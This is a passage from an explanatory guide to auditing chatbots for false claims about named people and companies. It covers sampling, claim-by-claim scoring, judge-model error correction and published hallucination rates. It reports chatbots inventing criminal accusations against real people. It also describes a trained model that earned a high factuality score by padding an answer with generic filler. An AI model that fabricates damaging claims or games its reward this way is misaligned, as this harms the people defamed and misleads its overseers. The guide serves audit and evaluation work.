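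An auditor can still reasonably use the programming interface to find out which model is better informed, but should not present its error rate as the product's. On AA-Omniscience, the study's benchmark of factual knowledge, the seven systems ranked in nearly the same order in both versions. The correlation between the rankings was 0.96, compared with an average of 0.52 over all nine benchmarks.

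An auditor also can't correct for the difference between the programming interface and the chat product by assuming that the product is always worse. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT responded to simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the interface as in the chat product, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the chat product. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same model through the interface two months apart, its behavior had completely reversed. The study did not measure factual accuracy, but a company can also change a model's answers about people without notice. Copilot's false answers about Martin Bernklau disappeared for three days and then returned, so an audit on one of those days would have missed them.

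A thorough audit runs the same questions in the product with its normal settings, in the product with search off if possible, and through the programming interface. Product tests are slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the companies or hitting their usage limits. At that speed, asking four questions about each of 200 names, five times each, would take 80 hours with one account. A product's terms of service may also restrict automated browsing.

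For every answer, the auditor should save the complete conversation, the date and time, the product or interface, the model name, and the subscription plan. The log should also include the language, location, memory and search settings, and any sources shown. Staufer and colleagues add the number of calls, which readers need to calculate a rate. The log should include refusals and failed attempts for the same reason. Missing records can also matter in court. Google objected that the activist Robby Starbuck had not disclosed the prompts behind the statements he sued over.

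### How many runs

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a false accusation may appear in some answers to a question and not in others. If it appears with probability p, the probability of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an accusation appears in 1 percent of answers, an auditor who runs the question 20 times has an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of seeing it at least once. With 300 runs, the chance rises to 95 percent.

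An auditor who gets n clean answers in a row can use the same formula to put an upper bound on p. The 95 percent bound is the value of p at which that result would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring. It equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Independent runs | Chance of seeing a 1 percent accusation | Upper 95 percent bound if none appears |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 45% |
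| 20 | 18% | 14% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |

Even if an accusation appears in none of 300 answers, its true rate could still be about 1 percent. At that rate, if a product answers a question about the person 10,000 times a year, up to 100 readers would see the accusation.

These figures assume that the runs are independent. Runs that repeat a question in the same conversation are not, because the earlier answers influence the later ones. If the product shows a stored answer again, that run adds no information. When the product searches the web, every run on one afternoon may use the same pages. Starting new chats and spreading the runs over several days and accounts reduces these problems, but the company is more likely to change the system during a longer audit. Reporting results by date makes such a change easier to spot.

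### Why more runs do not replace more names

Suppose a product always accuses one person in every 100 and never accuses anyone else. Asking about one randomly chosen person 300 times has only a 1 percent chance of revealing the problem, while asking once about each of 300 randomly chosen people has a 95 percent chance. Repeated runs measure how stable the answers about one person are, but an auditor needs more names to learn how the product treats people in general.

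The data from Wang and colleagues suggest that answers are often quite stable. In the chat products, two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8 percent of the time. If agreement is A and the overall error rate is e, the correlation between two runs on the same name is:

ρ = 1 − (1 − A) / (2e(1 − e))

If the error rate is 20 percent, for example, ρ is about 0.84. N names with m runs each give about as much information about the average error rate as Nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) names with one run each. Asking about 100 names five times each therefore produces 500 answers, but only about as much information as asking about 115 names once each. Asking about ten names 30 times each produces 300 answers, but only about as much information as asking about 12 names once each.

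Treating all answers as independent makes the results look more precise than they are. Varga gives margins of error of about 3 percentage points for the shares of fabricated sources. That is about what the margins would be if all 2,062 sources were independent, but the sources came from questions about only 100 firms. Wang and colleagues avoided this error when they compared consistency by treating the questions, rather than the individual runs, as their sample.

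The right balance between more names and more runs per name depends on the purpose. Someone investigating a complaint should run many questions about the person it concerns, because the main issue is how often the accusation appears. An auditor estimating a product's general error rate should use most of the runs on new names and a few on repeats to check stability. Each group also needs enough names. If 300 names are split equally into six groups, a group with no errors in one run per name still has an upper bound of about 6 percent on its error rate.

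### Testing on private persons and publishing the results

An audit question can disclose personal data, because the company behind the model receives the name along with any town, occupation or accusation in the prompt. In the study by Staufer and colleagues, the company received participants' names and the first two characters of the answers they entered, which the participants had explicitly agreed to. Consent also makes the audit more accurate, because a volunteer can confirm that no lawsuit exists, which public records can seldom prove.

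But volunteers may avoid the questions that worry people most. In a survey for the same project, people worried most about a model producing their phone number, medical conditions or home. When other participants could choose what to test, fewer than 3 percent chose phone numbers or medical conditions. An auditor can reduce this bias by asking volunteers to agree to a fixed set of questions in advance, while letting them withdraw. Invented names avoid the need for consent, but an auditor cannot use them to test how a model handles a real person's history, and has to check that nobody actually has the name.

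Publishing the answers can spread the false statements. English law in principle treats a person who repeats a libel as if they had made the statement themselves. Later models may also learn from the published text, as probably happened with Kevin Roose, and even a sentence that denies a crime puts the person's name next to the accusation. It is safer to publish the error rates, the question templates and the type of accusation, and to name only people who agree or who have already made their own case public. Even with the name removed, a person may be identifiable if the answer contains their town and profession.

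Withholding names makes the audit harder to check, but the auditor can let another researcher inspect the full log in confidence. The auditor should tell the people affected and the company about serious errors before publication. Telling the company can spoil an unfinished audit, because the company may block the name, as Microsoft apparently did with Bernklau's. For minor errors, the auditor can wait until the runs are complete. If a product is accusing a private person of a serious crime, protecting that person matters more than finishing the audit.

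## Checking answers claim by claim

A chatbot's answer about a person usually mixes true and false statements, so an auditor can't mark the whole answer right or wrong. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40 percent of the sentences combined supported and unsupported ones. The paper's method, also called FActScore, therefore breaks each answer into atomic claims, the smallest statements that a checker can judge true or false by themselves. Many later methods follow the same steps of splitting the answer, finding evidence, labeling each claim and computing a score.

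### From an answer to a score

Min and colleagues asked three chatbots for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. A language model drafted a list of the claims in each biography, and annotators corrected it. Other annotators discarded irrelevant claims and checked whether English Wikipedia supported the rest. The score of an answer y is the share of its claims that have support:

f(y) = (1/|A|) × Σ 1[C supports a], summed over every claim a in A

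Here A is the list of claims in the answer, |A| is the number of claims, and C is the source of evidence. The bracket equals 1 if C supports the claim and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the answers in which it did not abstain.

FActScore is averaged over answers, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. Suppose a model gives one answer with two claims, both supported, and another with 20 claims, 10 of them supported. Its FActScore is 75 percent, although only 12 of its 22 claims (55 percent) are supported. A model can also raise its score by abstaining often or saying very little, so Min and colleagues recommend also reporting the abstention rate and the average number of claims.

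Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version. One model splits the answer into claims, software retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and a judge model, which is also a language model, labels each claim "True" or "False" depending on whether the passages support it. For each chatbot, the best version came within 2 percentage points of the human score. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, so this doesn't show that the judge was right about 98 percent of claims. Labeling claims at random would have given ChatGPT about 50 percent, only 8 points below its human score of 58. An auditor complaining about a particular accusation needs a judge that is right about individual claims.

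Scores also depend on which models do the checking. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt the method with openly available models and rescored ten language models. GPT-4 scored 50 percent, compared with 73 and 60 percent in the two original versions, though the ten models' ranking barely changed. An auditor can therefore compare products' scores only if they come from the same procedure.

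The first step, splitting an answer into claims, can be done in more than one way. "The dog was brown and very tall" could be one claim or two. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, wrote detailed guidelines for splitting German administrative documents, but agreement among people and models still varied widely. Saving the list of claims along with the answer helps a second checker tell whether a disagreement is about the splitting or the evidence.

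### A biography scored by hand

Suppose a chatbot writes this about an invented person: "Jane Doe is a British architect who was born in Leeds in 1975. She studied at the University of Sheffield and founded Doe Studio in Manchester in 2004. She enjoys sailing. A court convicted her of fraud."

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| She is British | Interview in a trade magazine | Supported |
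| She is an architect | Professional register | Supported |
| She was born in Leeds | Interview in a trade magazine | Supported |
| She was born in 1975 | The company register gives 1976 | Contradicted |
| She studied at Sheffield | Confirmation from the university | Supported |
| She founded Doe Studio | Company register | Supported |
| The studio is in Manchester | Company register | Supported |
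| She founded it in 2004 | Company register | Supported |
| She enjoys sailing | None found | Cannot tell |
| A court convicted her of fraud | The judgment names another defendant and lists her as an expert witness | Contradicted |

Seven of the ten claims have support, so the score is 70 percent. If the last sentence had credited her with a prize she never won, the score would be the same.

An auditor can also count damaging claims separately. This answer contains one, and it is false. Over a whole audit, the auditor can report the share of answers that contain at least one false damaging claim. If 200 answers have ten claims each and four of the answers contain one false damaging claim, such claims appear in 2 percent of answers but make up 0.2 percent of all claims. The first figure is closer to a reader's chance of seeing one.

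### What a single score leaves out

Padding an answer can raise its score without making false statements any less likely. Adding ten obvious truths to Jane Doe's biography, such as "architects design buildings", would raise its score from 70 to 85 percent. *Core* (2024) is a method designed to resist padding with obvious or repeated facts.

Padding also happens in practice. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small language model with five methods meant to make models more factual. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one copy wrote that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. The formula that rewarded factual claims in training scored this answer 0.93 out of 1. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered the share of supported claims in biographies by 4 to 7 percentage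 points, although the filter also removed some relevant claims.

Omissions can mislead too. Min and colleagues describe a biography of Mary I of England that mentioned her exclusion from the line of succession but not how she returned to it and became queen. A living person's biography could mention an arrest, leave out the acquittal and still score 100 percent. *Beyond Precision* (2026) addresses omissions by ranking the facts that an answer should include and measuring how many of them it contains.

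FActScore also counts an error in a key claim the same as an error in a minor one. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) took answers to 6,733 questions and falsified or removed the most important fact in each. In one answer, they made Geronimo a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. Falsifying the key fact lowered FActScore by only about 5 to 7 percent, and removing it hardly changed the score. Their alternative labels the claims vital to the question and flags any answer where at least one of them lacks support. *MAD-Fact* (2025) instead gives a claim more weight if more models include it in their own reference answers.

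Both methods measure how much a claim matters to the question, not how much it could harm someone. An invented criminal conviction might be a side issue in an answer about an architect's buildings. But an auditor can adapt the rule from Wanner and colleagues to flag every answer with an unsupported damaging claim.

Checking claims separately also fails when a text merges two people who share a name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* describes a paragraph about "Dick Hanley" that scored 100 percent because Wikipedia contained evidence for each individual claim. The auditor has to decide which person the answer is about before looking for evidence, and accept only evidence about that person.

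### Where the evidence comes from

FActScore measures whether a chosen source supports a claim. If the source is incomplete, many true claims will count as errors. Amatya and colleagues measured this effect by checking the same biographies twice, first against ten web search results per claim and then against the person's Wikipedia article.

Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web supported, while the web supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia did. For the model without extra training, checking against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered the share of supported claims from 35 to 14 percent. The switch also changed the ranking of the models, and the choice of evidence affected scores more than any of the five training methods in the study did. Everyone in this comparison had a Wikipedia article, which most private people don't.

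The web covers more, but it contains false pages and copies of them. Ten sites that repeat one mistaken article are not ten independent sources. A search can also return text that a chatbot wrote, so an AI Overview should not count as evidence for another model's claim. It is better to start with the organization that made the record:

| Claim | Evidence to try first | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
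| Directorship or founding date | Company register | Informal roles and late filings |
| Degree or professional license | University or licensing body | Records that it will not release without consent |
| Conviction or lawsuit | Court records | Sealed cases and cases in other courts |
| Publication or public statement | The original text or recording | Later corrections |
| Private detail | The person | Things the person has forgotten or wants to hide |

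The auditor should record the date of the evidence as well as its source, because a claim about someone's job may have been true when the model's training data ended, even if it is false now. If two good sources disagree, the auditor should label the claim "cannot tell".

### Why "unsupported" does not mean "false"

A checker may find no support for a claim because the claim is false, because the evidence is missing, or because the search failed. Automatic methods often give all three cases the same label. Amatya and colleagues tested how this affected VeriScore, which they used to check claims against the web. Two of the researchers independently labeled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected. Its scores are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

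The two authors could choose "cannot tell from evidence" if the search results were too vague, contradicted each other or were about someone else. The comparison with VeriScore counted these claims as unsupported, so some rejections scored as correct may have been of true claims. An entity audit should report this label separately. A damaging claim with no evidence either way is still a serious failure, since the model had no good reason to make it, but the auditor should call it unsupported rather than false.

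Missing evidence sometimes counts against a claim. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity, a chatbot with web search. A single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. For another seven, the annotators had to read the whole page, often because it lacked a fact it should have mentioned if the claim were true. For example, Perplexity said that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but neither her page nor the film's page mentioned the other. It also said that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, which his page did not mention. The first omission is better evidence, since a film's page is more likely to list its cast than an actor's page is to list his donations.

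Suppose an auditor thinks, before searching, that a lawsuit is as likely to exist as not. If the auditor searches a court register that would list 95 percent of such lawsuits and doesn't find it, the probability that it exists falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 1), or about 5 percent. If the auditor instead searches only newspapers, which might report 20 percent of such lawsuits, and finds nothing, the probability falls only to 0.8/(0.8 + 1), or about 44 percent.

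### Checking that no lawsuit exists

An auditor cannot search every court in the world, so they have to narrow the claim to details they can check, such as any court, year, case number or newspaper article the model named. The false accusation against Jonathan Turley, for instance, cited a newspaper article that did not exist. A fabricated source shows that the model had no real evidence for the claim, but does not prove that the event never happened.

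The auditor should next search the records of the courts where the case would most likely be, using former names and alternative spellings. The defendant in a matching case may be a namesake, so the auditor should compare the defendant's date of birth, address or employer with the person's. Some courts do not let outsiders search by name, and others remove or seal certain cases. The finding should state these limits, for example "no case against this person in the records of this court from 2015 to 2026". The person's own denial adds to the evidence, though people may have a reason to deny a true accusation.

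If the auditor invented the lawsuit for a false-premise question, most of this work is unnecessary, though it is still worth checking that no real case matches it. A model's statement that someone has never been sued needs the same search, because a false denial is also an error.

### A researcher checks his own biography

Asking the person described solves much of the problem of finding evidence. For *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026), the software researcher Martin Monperrus sent many language models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" through their programming interfaces between April 2025 and February 2026. He set the models to give the least random output where possible, then read every answer and counted the incorrect facts.

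Of the 33 models in his results, 13 made no errors, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Among the models with the most errors, Kimi K2 made eight, Grok 4 made nine, and gpt-oss-20b made at least ten. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5.1 made two errors, although GPT-5 had made none three months earlier.

Most of the errors he describes are plausible details of an academic career, such as a wrong university, thesis topic or doctoral supervisor. Some models credited him with software he had not written or awards he had not won, and one invented a hobby, photography. He lists no invented crimes, so even the highest error counts don't show that a model would make seriously damaging claims about him.

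The counts are not error rates either, because he did not report how many claims each answer contained. The longest answer, from gpt-oss-20b, had the most errors and was about eight times as long as the shortest, from GPT-5 nano, which had none.

Monperrus then tested whether judge models could find the errors he had found. Precision is the share of a judge's flags that were correct, and recall is the share of the errors it flagged. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

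| Judge model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

These judges had an easier task than an auditor usually faces. Each received a list of all the incorrect facts that Monperrus had found in any model's answer, and only had to identify which ones appeared in the text. The test shows that a good judge can recognize known errors, which is useful for checking whether a company has corrected them, but not that it could discover new ones. Gemini 3 Pro was the best judge, yet it had made four errors in its own biography of Monperrus.

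The study covers one person and one prompt, and nobody else checked his labels. He considers himself representative of people who are not widely known, but he has a long public record as a researcher and knows of no namesakes. Both should make him easier to describe correctly than many private people. A larger version could combine his method with that of Staufer and colleagues, who had 303 people judge answers about themselves.

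### How often judge models agree with people

A judge model that has to find its own evidence makes more mistakes. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna to label claims in biographies and compared its labels with those of two people who could search the web. The comparison covered eight biographies in each of three languages. Cohen's kappa, in parentheses, measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

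| Language | Claims | Two people agreed | Judge and people agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 109 | 88.1% (0.73) | 75.7% (0.53) |
| German | 71 | 88.7% (0.76) | 85.9% (0.72) |
| Hindi | 71 | 100% (1.00) | 83.1% (0.63) |

In all three languages, the judge agreed with the two people less often than they agreed with each other. Surprisingly, agreement with the judge was lowest in English, but eight biographies per language are too few to rank the languages. Both people were study authors who did not speak German or Hindi and read machine translations of the claims. Their perfect agreement in Hindi therefore doesn't show that they would have judged the original text correctly.

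An agreement rate alone can also make a judge look better than it is. If 5 percent of claims are false, a judge that labels every claim true will agree with a perfect human checker 95 percent of the time while catching none of the errors. An auditor needs to know both the share of false claims that the judge catches and the share of true claims that it wrongly flags.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

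Suppose a judge flags 12 percent of all claims as false. On claims that people have already checked, it catches 88 percent of the false ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the true ones. If r is the real share of false claims, the judge's flags come from two groups:

0.12 = 0.88r + 0.05(1 − r)

Solving for r gives the corrected rate:

r = (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.88 − 0.05) = 0.084, or about 8.4 percent

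Out of 1,000 claims, about 84 would be false. The judge would catch 74 of them, miss 10 and wrongly flag 46 true claims, making 120 flags in total. The corrected rate is about right, but nobody knows which 46 flags are wrong. A person should check every damaging claim before the auditor reports it to a company or publishes it.

The accuracy of the correction depends on how accurately the two error rates are measured. If the 5 percent comes from 10 wrong flags among 200 true claims, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4 to 9 percent. The corrected share of false claims would then range from 11.2 down to 3.8 percent, even if the other figures were exact. The auditor should measure the judge's errors on the same kinds of people, questions and languages as in the audit. A judge that does well on celebrities may wrongly flag far more true claims about obscure people, because it finds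 less evidence about them.

### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

Prediction-powered inference corrects a judge's total without estimating the two error rates separately. People label a small random sample of the claims, and the judge labels both that sample and a much larger set. Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the basic formula, which in words is:

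estimated rate = judge's rate on the large set + (human rate − judge's rate) on the small sample

Suppose the judge flags 12 percent of 10,000 claims as false. People check another 250 claims and find that 23, or 9.2 percent, are false. The judge flags 32 of the same 250, or 12.8 percent, so it overestimates the rate by 3.6 points. Subtracting 3.6 points from 12 percent gives a corrected estimate of 8.4 percent.

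The main benefit is a smaller margin of error. A later version of the method multiplies the judge's labels by a weight, λ, which is lower when the judge is less reliable. In this example, the judge caught 20 of the 23 false claims and wrongly flagged 12 true ones, which makes the best weight about 0.6.

| Method | Estimated share of false claims | 95 percent margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 250 human labels only | 9.2% | ±3.6 points |
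| Basic formula | 8.4% | ±3.1 points |
| Weighted formula, λ = 0.6 | 8.7% | ±2.6 points |

People would have to check about 490 claims, almost twice as many, to reduce the margin to 2.6 points with human labels alone. Claims from the same answer are not independent, so the real margins would be wider.

Cowen-Breen and colleagues extended the method to several judges with different costs. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote biographies of 524 computer scientists, and the researchers estimated how often a biography was consistent with a known fact about the person. They started with 250 labeled pairs of a biography and a fact. As cheaper judges, they used one to three copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which debated each pair for up to two rounds. Their method chose how much to spend on each version of the debate. It gave more accurate estimates than the alternatives at every budget they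 tried, although at large budgets its 95 percent intervals contained the right answer about 1 percentage point less often than they should have.

The "true" labels in this experiment were majority votes of five judgments by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also written the biographies. Cowen-Breen and colleagues cite earlier work in which such votes agreed with human labels more than 95 percent of the time. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a stronger model's judgments using few resources, but any mistakes the two share would remain. The experiment also started from a list of known facts rather than from the claims in the biographies, so a biography could contain an invented conviction and still be consistent with every fact on the list.

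In an entity audit, people should label a random sample of the claims themselves. But serious accusations may be so rare that a sample of 250 contains only one or two, too few to estimate their rate. It makes sense, then, to have people check every claim the judge flags as damaging and to use prediction-powered inference for the rest. They should also check a random sample of the unflagged claims, in case the judge missed an accusation.

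## Measured error rates for people, companies and other named entities

Published error rates for leading chatbots range from below 1 percent to above 80 percent. Much of the difference comes from the denominator, the number by which researchers divide the errors. Four are common:

| Errors divided by | What the rate measures |
|---|---|
| All claims | How often a single statement is wrong |
| All answers | How often an answer contains at least one error |
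| All questions | How often a question leads to a wrong answer |
| Questions not answered correctly | How often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one |

The gap between error rates per claim and per answer widens as answers get longer. Zhao and colleagues compared five models on 5,891 names that none of them had refused to describe. They found support for 95.1 percent of GPT-4o's claims, but only 39.7 percent of its answers had support for every claim. Its error rate was therefore about 5 percent per claim and about 60 percent per answer.

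GPT-4o made about 27 claims per answer. If each had an independent 4.9 percent chance of lacking support, about 26 percent of answers (0.951²⁷) would have had no unsupported claims. The real share was higher, so the errors must have clustered in some answers, probably those about names the model had learned less about.

OpenAI's own figures show a similar gap. The company released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 with a safety report, *Update to GPT-5 System Card*. According to the website Aigazine, OpenAI found that 0.8 percent of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong, while 5.8 percent of its answers contained at least one major error.

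### Converting the AA-Omniscience rates

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. An automated system writes questions from authoritative sources and discards those that are ambiguous or too easy for current models. The models answer closed-book and are told to answer only if they are confident. A judge model then labels each answer correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

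The test's hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly. This can make a knowledgeable model look bad, because the more it knows, the fewer questions are left in the denominator. To get the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly, multiply:

wrong answers per question = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

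Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68.4 percent and a hallucination rate of 70 percent, according to figures reported in November 2026. This means it gave wrong answers to 70 percent of the 31.6 percent of questions it didn't answer correctly, or about 22 percent of all questions.

Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists an accuracy of 68 percent for the model and a net score of 46, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. These figures again put the share of wrong answers at 22 percent.

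OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly had an accuracy of 61.6 percent and a hallucination rate of 49.8 percent. That would mean it answered about 19 percent of questions incorrectly and had a net score of 42.5, which fits the published ranking, where the third-best score was 46.

The table shows the same calculation for other models. The last column excludes partial answers and abstentions, so it shows how often a definite answer was wrong. Some figures are calculated from a model's net score, and some rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

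| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Wrong among definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2025 questions* | | | | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% |
| *2026 questions* | | | | | |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62% | 19% | 19% | 50% | 24% |
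| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 70% | 24% |

Definite answers from Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were each wrong about 24 percent of the time, although Fable 5.1 has a much higher hallucination rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a far lower hallucination rate than both, but more than half of its definite answers were wrong because it answered so few questions correctly.

Scores from the two years are not strictly comparable. The 2025 version had 6,000 questions, while the current one has 3,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so progress since 2025 is probably greater than the table shows.

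With 3,000 questions and one run of each, a result of 22 percent has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The company's published questions could also have been in the models' training data, but this doesn't seem to have raised their scores. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

### The newest models

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the results page, at 4 percent, so it gave wrong answers to at most 4 percent of all questions. But it was not among the three models with the best net scores. With so few wrong answers, it must have answered no more than about half of the questions correctly to miss the top three. Much of its low error rate must therefore come from abstaining or giving partial answers.

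The hallucination rates for OpenAI's newest models are higher. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put them at 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra was second in accuracy to Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate is about nine points above the one reported for GPT-6 Astra, but it still gives fewer wrong answers overall if its accuracy is above about 68 percent.

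### What a knowledge test can predict about people

AA-Omniscience tests difficult factual knowledge in general, not claims that could damage someone's reputation. Its questions include which Privy Council case of 2020 dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law, and what the heating value of coal coke is to one decimal place. Every question has a correct answer, so the test cannot measure whether a model would invent a lawsuit.

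The questions are also hard on purpose. A model that gets 22 percent of them wrong will do better on the everyday facts that most people ask about. But few users tell a chatbot to answer only if it is confident, and models may guess more without that instruction.

Model rankings may not carry over to people either. When Jackson and colleagues divided the 2025 results into six fields, including law, health and business, three companies each had a model that came first in at least one field.

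For private persons, the hallucination rate may still be more informative than the share of all questions answered wrongly. If a model knows nothing about someone, its accuracy on questions about that person is close to zero, so the share it answers wrongly is about equal to its hallucination rate. A model with a rate of 70 percent would answer about 70 percent of specific questions about the person wrongly, and one with a rate of 4 percent would answer about 4 percent wrongly.

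That prediction assumes that a model treats an unknown person like an unknown fact about coal. That assumption may be wrong, because developers also train models to be careful with personal information, and the Apertus models mostly refused to write biographies of private people. An auditor could test it by asking the same models specific questions about invented names.

### People and rare names in WildHallucinations

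*WildHallucinations* measured errors about named entities directly, but with models from 2024 or earlier. Its 118,785 answers came from 15 models, 11 of them closed-book. The table shows the share of unsupported claims for five of these, excluding abstentions.

| Model | Names it answered about | People | Finance | Geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 73% | 6% | 8% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 12% | 9% | 6% |
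| Llama 3 70B | 88% | 19% | 14% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 20% | 11% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 41% | 18% | 15% |

Four of the five models made more unsupported claims about people than about places, and the gap was widest for Mistral 7B, the weakest model. The exception was Claude 3 Haiku, which also abstained most often.

Abstention seems to explain most of Haiku's advantage. Across all the names each model answered about, 6.6 percent of Haiku's claims lacked support, compared with 11.2 percent of GPT-3.5's. When Zhao and colleagues looked only at the 5,891 names that all five leading models had answered about, the figure was 6.3 percent for both. GPT-3.5 did worse overall because it also wrote about names that other models had declined.

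The closed-book models also did worse on rare names than on common ones. For this comparison and the one between entities with and without a Wikipedia page, Zhao and colleagues used a stricter score, in which an answer earns a point only if every claim in it has support. Abstentions count as failures, so a model could score low on obscure names because it declined to answer rather than because it made up claims. Abstentions are unlikely to be the main reason for the Wikipedia gap, however, because it was widest for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which abstained on fewer than 5 percent of all names.

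The percentages are rough for two other reasons. For 50 entities, Zhao and colleagues checked the claims that their automatic method had marked as unsupported and found that 19 to 27 percent were not real mistakes, which makes the models look worse than they were. But many of the supported claims were trivial, such as "The University of Cambridge is a university", which makes the models look better.

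The differences between groups of names will probably last longer than the rates. Newer models make far fewer errors, and some made none when Monperrus asked for his own biography. But the reasons to expect more errors about rare names also apply to newer models.

### From PersonQA to errors that users report

OpenAI used to publish results from PersonQA, its own test of publicly available facts about people. In April 2025 its system card for two new models gave these hallucination rates:

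| Model | Hallucination rate on PersonQA |
|---|---|
| o1 (older model) | 16% |
| o3 | 33% |
| o4-mini | 48% |

The newer models did worse than the older one, so a newer model from the same company can be less reliable about people. An auditor should therefore repeat an audit when a product changes models. An error rate can rise because a model knows less or because it guesses more often, and these figures alone do not show which happened here.

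OpenAI's more recent reports use a different test. The only hallucination test in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. The new model answers the same request, and OpenAI measures how often its answer contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged error. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often.

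The same test is the only one listed under hallucinations in two OpenAI reports from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. None of the three reports lists PersonQA.

Real conversations are closer to everyday use than a quiz, but this test is a poor substitute for one about people. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were prone to errors, and it warns that they do not represent ordinary use. Some of the improvement in new models could also come from how OpenAI selected the cases. A conversation enters the test because an earlier model once gave a wrong answer, and if chance played a part, even that same model might get it right on a second try.

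A bigger problem for an entity audit is that users can only flag errors they notice. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a new neighbor and reads about an invented conviction has no reason to doubt it. The neighbor would recognize the error but does not see the answer. A test built from users' complaints will therefore tend to miss the most harmful errors about private people.

OpenAI has also announced improvements as relative reductions. According to a summary in Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5 percent fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts, and 37.3 percent fewer inaccurate claims in conversations that users had flagged. Without the original rate, these figures do not show how many errors remain. For example, a fall from 40 to 19 percent and a fall from 2 to 0.95 percent are both reductions of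 52.5 percent.

Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, also told Fortune (2026) that the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not always properly explain how the company ran its evaluations. According to the magazine, OpenAI's blog post on the model gave the highest score it reached at any effort level on each evaluation, so a user whose product runs at a lower setting may get worse results.

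### Companies, countries and languages

Neither AA-Omniscience nor *WildHallucinations* gives an error rate for companies. The business questions in AA-Omniscience test knowledge of the field. *WildHallucinations* mixes companies with other entities and spreads them across groups. Its finance group includes a regulator's unit, a cryptocurrency network and a data service, while Carnival Cruise Line is in the transportation group. The data are public, so a researcher could pick out the companies and sort them by size and country. This first measurement would take little work, although the models are old.

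Evidence on company size is limited, since Varga's comparison of Hungarian firms counted only fabricated sources. If models make more errors about facts that rarely appear in their training text, they should make more errors about small firms and firms from countries that produce little of that text. But people also ask about large firms' lawsuits, executives and products, which gives models more opportunities for error.

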